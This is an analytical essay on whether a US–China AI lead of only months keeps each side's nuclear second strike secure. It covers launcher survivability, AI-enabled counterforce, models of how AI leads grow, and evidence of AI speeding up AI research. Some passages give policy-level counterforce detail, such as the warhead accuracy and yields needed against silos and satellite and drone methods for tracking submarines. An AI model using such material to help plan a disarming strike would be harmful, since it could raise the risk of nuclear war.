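# Does a narrow AI gap between the United States and China preserve mutual nuclear vulnerability?

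## The claim and the nuclear balance it concerns

Mutual nuclear vulnerability is the condition in which each of two nuclear rivals could absorb a nuclear attack from the other and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability, and many credit it with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from open war. The United States and China, which lead the world in artificial intelligence, now have a similar but less even balance. Some writers on AI strategy fear that very advanced AI would let one of them escape mutual vulnerability by finding and destroying the other's weapons before they could be launched. Others expect the balance to hold, partly because neither country is far ahead in AI. If Chinese AI trails American AI by only months, China would soon have much the same tools for protecting its forces as the United States had for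 threatening them.

A second-strike capability limits how far one state can coerce another. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology competition with China at the White House, explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The outcome of a dispute between nuclear states depends on which side cares more and will run the greater risk of escalation, so the richer or better-armed side does not automatically win. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power to force Russia to give way on matters that Russian leaders regard as vital. Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, however. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low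 to make a nuclear threat believable. A country that lost the AI race but kept its second-strike capability might therefore lose proxy wars and influence abroad while still deterring an invasion of its own territory.

### How the weapons survive

The size of an arsenal matters less than the number of warheads that would still work after the worst attack the enemy could mount. Nuclear states try to keep that number high by using several kinds of launcher, each hard to destroy for a different reason. The United States has a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, but Britain relies on submarines alone.

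Missiles in silos cannot be hidden, so their survival depends on thick walls, which only a near-direct hit will defeat, and on quick launch. Crews keep them ready to fire, and a government whose satellites or radars detect an attack can launch them before the incoming warheads land. The danger of this policy, called launch on warning, is that a false alarm could trigger a launch, and there have been several false alarms.

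Russia and China also carry intercontinental missiles on large trucks. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not tolerate nuclear weapons on its highways. Once dispersed, the trucks move in short bursts, at night or under cloud, and hide beneath netting or in tunnels. An attacker would have to find all of them, deep inside enemy territory, within minutes or hours. Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern boats are so quiet that submerged submarines sometimes collide. By Winter-Levy's figure, one boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attack. Bombers can take off at short notice and, unlike missiles, can turn back.

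These protections are weaker in peacetime than they sound. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, stresses in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison, bombers sit at known airfields, and most navies have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. An attacker who struck without warning would have to search only for the few submarines at sea and could target everything else in advance. In a crisis, the search would be far larger.

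China's force is growing fast from a small base. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it has about 620 warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, new silos add 350 launchers to about 140 older ones, and the Pentagon believes that some 100 of the new silos already hold missiles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute calculates that even with more than 1,000 warheads in 2030, China would have only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile, as reported in Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. A missile in a silo may also not have a warhead on it. Kristensen (2026) judges, with considerable uncertainty, that China had mounted about 34 warheads on its missiles in January 2026. If that is right, most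 of the arsenal was in storage, and China would have faced a sudden attack with a much smaller ready force than the total suggests.

Retaliation also requires someone to order the launch of surviving weapons. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communication links through which a state detects an attack and gives that order. The American version has more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

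### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Lalwani names three ways an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation. It could destroy the victim's weapons, which strategists call a splendid first strike; disable command and control, so that the surviving weapons never receive an order; or shoot down the missiles the victim launches. A splendid first strike is the extreme case of counterforce, meaning attack on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. In practice an attacker would combine all three methods. A cyberattack on command links might delay retaliation for an hour while the attacker hunted the remaining truck-mounted launchers, and missile defence would then have to stop only the missiles that survived. A disarming strike is a first strike that, backed by missile defence, leaves the victim unable to retaliate with unacceptable damage.

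AI could help with each part. Satellites and signals intercepts already supply more data than human analysts can process. Software that fused the data could shrink the area in which a launcher might be hiding, and so reduce the number of warheads needed to blanket it. To find submarines, AI might combine sonar, magnetic readings and satellite radar images of faint wakes on the surface. Lieutenant General Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that reliable detection of submerged submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. AI could also find software flaws in command networks, and it might help interceptors tell real warheads from decoys.

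The defender has countermeasures, many of them cheap. It can string netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or broadcast recorded submarine noise underwater. It can add decoys to its missiles for less than the attacker pays for interceptors. Command systems also have fallbacks in case the government has been killed. A British submarine commander who concludes that the country has been destroyed opens a sealed letter from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation automatically. The attacker cannot rehearse, because probing the real command network to test its malware might look like the start of the war.

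How much of an arsenal must survive to deter an attack is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. Advocates of "damage limitation", long the policy of the American government, see a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A leader who agreed with them might act on a capability well short of perfect, which would require less advanced AI than a perfect one.

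### Why AI strategists worry

The strongest fears concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that alone controlled such AI could make a bid for "strategic monopoly", and that its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project before it got that far. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defense of that paper, argues that sole possession might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, less because of any particular weapon than because the leader would invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. This is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

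Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose claim Goldstein and Salib examine, expects superintelligent systems to locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. The weapons are old, simple and not connected to any network an intruder could enter. Submarines are hard to find because sound carries poorly through churning seawater, and no amount of intelligence changes that. Goldstein and Salib think an attack on the systems that transmit launch orders is more plausible.

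### The near-parity claim in four premises

No one writer sets out the whole argument that a narrow AI gap protects the nuclear balance. Put together from several, it has four premises:

1. A disarming capability requires an AI lead above some minimum size.
2. The actual lead between the United States and China is smaller than that.
3. Copying, theft and publication will keep the lead small.
4. The trailing country will use its own AI to protect its nuclear forces in time.

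"Lead" here means the time the trailing side needs to reach the leader's current AI capability, and near-parity means a lead of months rather than years. The closest thing to a single statement of the near-parity claim is in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, where the AI policy analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*. They give three separate reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, any one of which might be enough. Progress might stay gradual, with China only about six months behind, as they saw it in 2025; China could probably steal the leading models; and nuclear states could harden their forces without leading in AI. The near-parity claim combines these reasons into one argument, so it needs all three to hold.

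The clearest source for premise 1 is Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney argues that there is no finish line that would give the United States supremacy if it crossed a week before China. In Delaney's view, supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, and China would probably not be disempowered if its AI stayed nearly as good. Pimpale, who is much more worried about a disarming strike, agrees that a smaller lead makes one harder, but gives no figure for the minimum lead required. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief goes further, arguing that a lead of a few months is militarily almost meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That may be true of armed forces in general, but it is less obviously true of a small, secret programme with one purpose.

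For premise 2, most estimates of the lead fall between three and seven months, and "How far Chinese models trail American ones" discusses how well anyone can measure it. A harder problem is that a lead in months does not determine the capability gap, the difference between what the two sides' AI can do at a given moment. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point against Wildeford and Delaney. If AI systems took over AI research and did a decade's work in a year, a rival six months behind would be missing about five years of progress at the old pace.

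The best-known version of Premise 3 is that China is a fast follower, a developer that reaches each capability soon after the leader, partly by learning from it. Delaney lists this among the reasons China might not bother to sabotage American projects: Beijing may expect to catch up, or to keep stealing model weights (a model's trained parameters) deep into a period of rapid progress. But Delaney adds that China is short of computing power and might not stay competitive even with the same models. Pimpale rejects the premise, arguing that the leading laboratories are close together today largely because researchers take secrets with them when they change employers, and that governments could stop this once AI became a matter of national security. Stronger AI also helps to build its successor, which widens any existing lead. Pimpale therefore thinks it fairly likely that one country will pull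 ahead, but is not confident which.

The fullest case for premise 4 is in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that sorts nuclear states by whether they have their own AI. It argues that a large American lead would probably not be enough to disarm China, because China has a domestic AI industry and could automate its factories and develop new deterrents. Doubt about whether a first strike would work gives China time to make its forces harder to destroy, which prolongs the doubt and gives it more time. Russia has more warheads and a more varied force but almost no ability to compete in AI, and the essay argues that the same delay would do it little good in the end. On this argument, a modest arsenal backed by good AI is safer in the long run than a huge one without it.

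Winter-Levy would set a lower bar for the follower than Pimpale, since netting, decoys and faster trucks need no advanced AI. Pimpale's reason for a higher bar is that the attacker will be working on ways around the follower's countermeasures, and better AI will get it through each round sooner. Some defences also carry risks. Goldstein and Salib expect a state that feared disarmament to give more people the authority to launch, or to build "dead hand" systems that fire unless someone keeps stopping them. Either would strengthen the second strike but make an accidental war more likely.

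### Two speeds

For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster, in calendar time, than the threatened states adapt. If it does, a window of vulnerability opens. This can happen either because AI is improving very quickly or because a government is slow to react.

The comparison gives the lead a definite place in the argument. Let *B* be the build time, from the day the leader has good enough AI to the day it fields a disarming capability. Let *L* be the lead and *A* the adaptation time, which the threatened state needs to notice the danger and restore its second strike. If the follower cannot start adapting until its own AI is equally good, it stays safe as long as

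*L* + *A* < *B*.

If the build time is two years, the low end of Pimpale's estimate of two to five years once a country has a sufficient lead, and the lead is seven months, the follower has seventeen months to adapt. A two-year lead would leave it none. But if decoys, dispersal and higher alert are enough, the follower need not wait for better AI. *L* then drops out of the condition, and the follower only has to adapt faster than the leader can build (*A* < *B*). Even a large lead might then be harmless, and a small one would not guarantee the safety of a state that reacted slowly.

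The quantities are also related. A leader whose AI keeps improving may shorten *B*, and *A* depends on what the follower can see. The follower would easily notice an ocean filling up with sensors or thousands of interceptors going into orbit. But if the leader merely became much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, the follower might not know that it needed to adapt.

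## Models of how an AI lead grows, shrinks and turns into power

The near-parity claim assumes that a disarming capability requires a lead above some minimum (premise 1) and that copying, theft and publication will keep the actual lead small (premise 3). Nobody can test either premise by experiment, so theorists have built simple models of a race between a leader and a follower. A head start of a few months ends in domination in some of these models and disappears in others. Much of the difference comes from how much of the leader's progress the modeller expects to stay secret.

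### A thirty-year lead, compressed

Most of this work is about decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. A state could have such an advantage and be too cautious or too scrupulous to use it, or could try and fail. Having it requires more than the ability to disarm a rival, since a state that could destroy another's nuclear forces might still be unable to rule the world. But no state could dominate a nuclear power without some way to counter its second strike. A claim that a certain AI lead would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage over China therefore implies that the United States could counter China's second strike.

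Bostrom pictured a single project improving its own AI so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Sceptics thought this unrealistic. Borrowing a comparison from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, they expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many competitors trading and stealing one another's ideas, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the sceptics' comparison but still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

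Kokotajlo's argument starts from the claim that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and the steamships that replaced them were obsolete a decade or so later. A fighter aircraft could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. Germany in 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had roughly a 90 per cent chance of defeating the rest of the world combined, equivalent to a lead of about 400 points on the chess rating scale.

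If thirty years was enough then, and progress in the age of AI runs *s* times faster, the same superiority should take only 30/*s* years to build. At ten times the industrial pace the decisive lead is three years, and at a hundred times it is a little under four months. Leads of that length are common in technology. Secrecy need not be perfect. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb. Kokotajlo also doubted that leaks and espionage would speed up by nearly a factor of ten, because people and institutions would still be much the same.

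By Kokotajlo's rule, an eight-month American lead over China, a little more than most estimates, would be decisive only if progress ran at least 45 times faster than in the industrial era. That factor is within Kokotajlo's range, but a three-month lead would need a factor of 120, which is beyond it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, scored about the same on cybersecurity in October 2026 as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A lead of that length would need a factor of 50 to 60.

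One reader disputed the history, objecting that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel if it had fought in 1910, because the industry of the time could not have supplied its tanks. The same reader noted that the United States suffered a political defeat in Afghanistan despite something close to a thirty-year advantage over an enemy whose heavy weapons were mostly left over from a war that ended in 1989. A more serious problem with applying Kokotajlo's examples to nuclear weapons is that they all involve forces that fight each other. A wooden fleet that loses to ironclads can no longer fight, but a nuclear force that loses nine-tenths of its warheads may still be able to destroy several cities. We cannot infer from the record of battleships and aircraft how large a technological lead would be needed to destroy the last tenth.

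### Hoarded ideas and clock time

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument for a different reason. He had measured a lead both by the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, and by the time the follower will take to acquire them, as if the two measures were the same. As everybody innovates faster, a fixed number of secret ideas keeps the leader ahead for less time.

Suppose a leader has a hoard of unshared advances that would take the follower twelve months to match at today's pace. If both sides speed up tenfold and the hoard stays the same size, the follower needs only 1.2 months. If instead neither side shares anything and the follower travels the same path a year behind, the lead stays at twelve months however fast they go, but after a tenfold speed-up those months contain ten times as much progress. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three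 seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, but the distance between them grows.

| Pace of progress | Lead, if the hoard stays fixed | Capability gap, if the hoard stays fixed | Lead, if nobody shares | Capability gap, if nobody shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 months | 1 year | 12 months | 1 year |
| 10 times faster | 1.2 months | 1 year | 12 months | 10 years |
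| 100 times faster | under 4 days | 1 year | 12 months | 100 years |

*The capability gap is in years of progress at today's pace.*

With a fixed hoard, acceleration does not help the leader. Faster progress shortens the lead that Kokotajlo thought decisive, but it shortens the lead the hoard provides in the same proportion. A leader who begins one year ahead of the follower therefore ends up no closer to the equivalent of a thirty-year lead. Kokotajlo wrote in the retraction that holding on to a three-year lead throughout a period of accelerated progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

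The realistic case is somewhere in between, because every developer draws on public research. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90 per cent from public work. In an invented example, the leader holds 100 secret ideas and the follower acquires 100 new ones a year, so the lead is one year. If the follower's pace then rises to 1,000 a year, mostly from public research, the lead shrinks to less than two months, even if the leader's secret stock grows by half to 150.

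So we can't compare 0.3 to 3 years with a lead of eight months until we know how much the leader keeps to itself. If nobody shares anything, eight months at 45 times the old pace equals thirty years of progress at the old pace, and Kokotajlo's original conclusion stands. If the stock of unshared research stays fixed, the same acceleration shrinks the eight-month lead to about five days. Kokotajlo's revised guess was that a single corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no calculation for that figure, and said he was confused about how to reconcile the model with the many sudden upsets in the historical balance of power.

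One reader of the retraction asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, that the model was a bit rough, and that there was probably a better version that tied decisive advantage to ideas. The objection makes little difference if the hoard is fixed, because the capability gap is then constant too. It matters a great deal if both sides are secretive, because the gap could then grow from one year's worth of progress to ten while the lead stayed at twelve months. A government that measured only the lead in time would conclude that nothing had changed. Hendrycks and Khoja have this case in mind in their reply to Wildeford and Delaney.

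Whether the lead in calendar time or the capability gap matters more probably depends on the weapon. If the leader must first build a lot of hardware, calendar time matters more, because the follower can catch up in AI and adapt during construction. A leader that only needs to run better software on data it already collects can exploit the capability gap at once. Kokotajlo assumed that everything speeds up together, including factories. If research speeds up but construction does not, a lead of months gives the attacker much less advantage than his rule implies.

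Uneven acceleration can also help the leader. Another reader suggested that AI research might speed up far more than espionage, leaks and staff moves between companies, which all depend on people, so the leader would gain secrets faster than it lost them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

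### Why states can hoard when companies cannot

Christiano had objected to the original argument on economic grounds. A company that refuses to sell its inventions gives up income it needs for further research and loses access to the private inventions that other companies sell to each other. If AI is making the economy grow very quickly, these losses are large enough that the company falls behind competitors who trade. He also thought that computing power, energy and data contribute more to AI progress than brilliant people talking to one another. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need to account for a large part of the world's spending, and by then it would be a coalition of states rather than a company.

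This is a good objection to the idea of one laboratory taking over the world, but it applies much less to a government, as Christiano conceded. He fully agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo had already described how a state could tax an economy that runs on openly traded AI and spend the money on a secret project, so the project would never have to sell anything.

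The near-parity claim is about two such states, so Christiano's confidence that competition and trade will prevent any one firm from pulling far ahead does not apply to it. His emphasis on computing power is a further problem for the claim, because China, as Delaney notes, has less computing power than the United States. The cars in the motorway comparison are identical. If the follower can work at only half the leader's pace, it needs two years to reproduce a hoard of twelve months of the leader's research. Copying could make up the difference, and "How the trailing side keeps up" covers how well it has worked so far.

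### RAND's model of economic divergence

Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, uses a model with several quantities, whereas Kokotajlo's has only one, ideas. Sytsma ran his model thousands of times. He asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work a human can) turns into a permanent economic lead. He calls this a decisive economic advantage, meaning that the gap reinforces itself and the follower cannot restore the balance in any useful amount of time.

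The model compares a leading and a following bloc on three dimensions. Technology quality is how capable each side's AI is. Deployment intensity is how widely its economy uses that AI. Hardware capacity is the stock of chips, data centres and power that runs it. Write *x*, *z* and *h* for the three gaps, on a logarithmic scale where zero means parity, and *y* for the gap in income per head. Then

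change in *x* per year = φ + λ₁*x* + β*z*

change in *z* per year = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

change in *h* per year = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. β represents learning by doing, in which wide use produces data that improve the technology. ρ represents the tendency of better AI to attract more users, and μ the tendency of a richer bloc to buy more hardware. A further term slows deployment when it outpaces the available hardware.

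Most depends on λ₁. If it is negative, the technology gap closes by itself as knowledge spreads; a value of −0.14 halves the gap in about five years. If it is positive, better AI helps to produce still better AI and the gap widens without limit. Sytsma identifies this case with an intelligence explosion. But the gap can also widen when λ₁ is negative. If hardware is plentiful, that happens when

βρ > λ₁λ₂,

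that is, when the loop between use and improvement is stronger than the forces that spread technology and saturate markets. If hardware is scarce, a similar loop can run through income, as the leader spends its extra earnings on data centres, uses them to deploy more AI, and earns more.

None of these conditions depends on the size of the lead. A lead of any size grows if the feedback is strong enough and eventually disappears if the feedback is too weak. This is a problem for premise 1, at least in its economic form, because analysts would need to watch the strength of the feedback rather than whether the lead passes a threshold in months.

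Sytsma's simulations, which drew 4,000 sets of values at random from wide ranges, support this. The gap closed in only 20 to 24 per cent of runs, and that share hardly changed whether the head start lasted three months or twenty-four. But a longer head start made the divergence worse. With three months, the leader became a hundred times richer than the follower within twenty years in 39 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on how quickly investment responded. With twenty-four months, this happened in 58 to 62 per cent. In the remaining divergent runs, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

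These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λ₁ evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the runs began with a technology gap that widens on its own. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent were in that group. He acknowledges that the values for learning by doing (β) and for the pull of better technology on deployment (ρ) have no empirical basis, and he let both vary from 0 to 1. The fastest diffusion and saturation in his ranges make λ₁λ₂ equal to 0.108, which the product of β and ρ exceeds when each is only a third. With narrower or lower ranges, many more runs would end in convergence. The results are less sensitive to the threshold for an extreme outcome, since lowering it from a hundredfold to a fiftyfold gap adds only about one percentage point to the share of such outcomes.

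The upper limit on λ₁ depends on how much of the speed-up from automated research stays private, the same unknown that undid Kokotajlo's argument. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software improvements double the effective computing power of AI every six months. He supposes that automated research quadruples the pace of software progress, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains a lasting advantage after imitation. Together these give a λ₁ of about 0.5, at which the technology gap doubles in less than a year and a half. He cites research for the share that matters to the economy but none for the share that remains a lasting advantage. If only a twentieth of the speed-up stayed private, λ₁ would be about 0.1, and the gap would take almost seven years to double.

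The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its AI research, and the model holds λ₁ constant for twenty years. If the follower automated its own research six months later, that assumption would be wrong for nearly all of the period, so near-parity, if it lasted, would make the most dramatic runs less plausible. Sytsma also notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off at some large size instead of growing indefinitely.

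He also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package he tried, modelled on tight controls over advanced chips and supply chains, succeeded in 93 per cent of cases without self-feeding technology but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. Acting earlier helped more than taking stronger measures. It is not obvious how China could impose such controls on the United States, which is better placed to impose them on China.

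### AI that does AI research

Whether λ₁ is positive is partly an empirical question, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The main way a lead could widen is through AI that speeds up AI research, because a laboratory with better models would then improve them faster than its rivals.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that growth in computing power did not explain the increase. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent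 of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The doubling comes from one index of test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The evidence for the pace is therefore fairly good, but outsiders will find it harder to judge what caused it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic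 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Those redactions are hoarding in Kokotajlo's sense, and they suggest that Anthropic thinks it has something worth keeping from its competitors.

According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, doubling the pace of overall AI progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. (Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so for the total to double, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour must become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which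 raises the present figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but that is weaker than evidence that it will continue. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

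Tests of AI as an independent researcher suggest that the present speed-up has limits. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether recent frontier models could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The published technique lets a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of its gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This result is compatible with METR's findings, because an assistant that writes code, runs experiments and tunes parameters can make human researchers much faster even if it can't find new methods by itself. But an intelligence explosion of the kind in Sytsma's model would presumably need AI that can do both kinds of work.

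The American lead over China depends less on how much one company speeds up than on how soon Chinese developers achieve the same speed-up. Suppose China is six months behind when American progress doubles in pace. If Chinese developers achieve the same doubling six months later, then after a year the lead is still six months, but the capability gap has doubled to twelve months of progress at the old pace. If they never achieve it, both the lead and the gap grow to eighteen months after a year. A doubling is far below the 45-fold acceleration at which an eight-month lead would satisfy Kokotajlo's rule. At twice the old pace, eight months amounts to sixteen months of ordinary progress.

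### Nuclear forces are missing from the models

None of these models includes nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo's covers projects and ideas, and Sytsma's covers income. Sytsma notes that a decisive economic advantage does not mean an ability to coerce, and that whether it leads to military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice. Russia, for example, keeps its second-strike capability against a rival whose economy is fifteen times the size of its own, three times the gap at which Sytsma's follower tries to intervene. Sytsma's worst cases are far more extreme, but even those with self-feeding technology take about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. A state with nuclear weapons could do a lot to protect them in that time.

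Other theorists put the answer into the assumptions. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who must each decide when to deploy a very advanced AI that might cause a global catastrophe. In simplified form, let *p* be the probability that the AI is safe, *V* the winner's prize, *S* what the second mover gets, and *D* the cost of a catastrophe, which falls on both. The first mover expects *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* and the second *pS* − (1 − *p*)*D*. The advantage of going first is the difference,

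*p*(*V* − *S*),

and *D* has dropped out. However terrible the catastrophe, it gives neither side a reason to wait. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which both sides therefore race to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

The result depends on *S* being close to zero, which Tan assumes without showing. He assumes that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence takes away the other's military, political and economic sovereignty. A successful disarming strike would have that effect, but whether one would succeed is the question in dispute. If the second mover still had a working nuclear deterrent, it would keep its territory and government, *S* would be well above zero, and the incentive to race would be weaker. Tan's own analysis supports this, since one of his two remedies is an agreement to share the prize, and a secure second strike would have some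 of the same effect without an agreement. Citing the suicide region as evidence that near-parity cannot protect China is therefore circular.

To test premise 1 directly, a model would have to convert a capability gap into a number of surviving warheads. It would need the chance of finding each type of launcher, the share of retaliatory missiles that defences could stop, and the rate at which the follower could add decoys or disperse its forces. All of these values would depend on both the leader's software and how many sensors and interceptors it has had time to build.

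## What a disarming strike would need and how long it would take to build

Engineers can estimate some of the quantities the models leave out. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker would have to do at once: stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its missile submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, shoot down whatever survived, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks that no law of physics prevents this and that nobody has done it because it would cost too much. He estimates that if AI made the hardware cheap, a country with a sufficient lead could have a disarming capability in two to five years. Premise 1 of the near-parity claim, that such a capability requires a lead above some minimum size, depends on whether that estimate is right and on what the other side could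 do in the meantime.

### What the attacker already has

To defeat launch on warning, an attacker has to hit the silos before the victim's leaders can order a launch. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China. A missile fired on a flatter path from a submarine near the coast can cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whose work Pimpale draws on, thought in 2006 that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and respond. The attacker could lengthen the delay by jamming communications, killing the leadership or hacking the warning system.

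Pimpale considers this the most achievable requirement and the one that depends least on AI, because the submarines and missiles already exist. Secrecy is the hard part, because several military services would have to prepare for months, and a single leak might send the victim's trucks and submarines out of their bases.

Silos do not move, so destroying them depends on the accuracy and number of warheads. Lieber and Press counted 799 targets in Russia, including silos, airfields and garrisons, and assigned 2,890 warheads to them. More accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with fewer and smaller warheads. According to Pimpale, a warhead that typically lands within 50 metres of a silo can destroy it with a 5-kiloton explosion, and one that lands within 10 to 15 metres needs only 0.3 kilotons.

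Smaller explosions also weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In a 1986 simulation of an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads, fallout killed between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks that very small warheads could reduce the toll to tens of thousands, and he expects the better guidance they need to come mostly from software. But Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, note in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. An attacker that insisted on few civilian deaths might therefore have to wait longer for its warheads than for its satellites.

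### Finding the submarines

Submarines are harder, because nobody has the equipment to find all of another country's boats at sea. Pimpale proposes two kinds of satellite and a fleet of underwater drones. Radar satellites would look for the faint surface wake of a moving submarine. Radar works at night and through cloud, but a boat that goes deeper or slower leaves a fainter wake. Lidar satellites would send pulses of light into the sea and time the reflections, which could reveal even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Clouds block the light, though an attacker can choose a clear day. Neither kind of satellite can detect submarines under sea ice.

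A sighting also goes out of date quickly. By Pimpale's figure, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a modern submarine within about 2.25 miles, and a submarine moving at five knots would leave that circle in less than half an hour. The attacker therefore needs almost continuous coverage, or drones that follow each submarine. Current drones cannot follow submarines this way, because navigating shallow or icy water without a crew is difficult and the diesel engines that give them enough range are noisy. Pimpale expects AI to solve the navigation problem. He thinks a small nuclear power source to replace the diesel engines would take a year or more to develop, and that a country with a large enough advantage in AI research could have the whole surveillance system working in two to four years.

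Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, considers many of the same technologies but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects the protection of missile submarines to improve faster than the means of hunting them, so that they remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years. He bases this partly on the limits of software. A detector sensitive enough to catch every submarine also produces many false alarms, and the defender can make detection harder still with jamming and decoys.

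China keeps its missile submarines close to home, probably in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, where it can install sensors and mines far more easily than the United States can. American attack submarines would have to enter those waters to hunt them, and the United States had only 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. One drawback for China is that shallow water makes submarine wakes easier to see from space.

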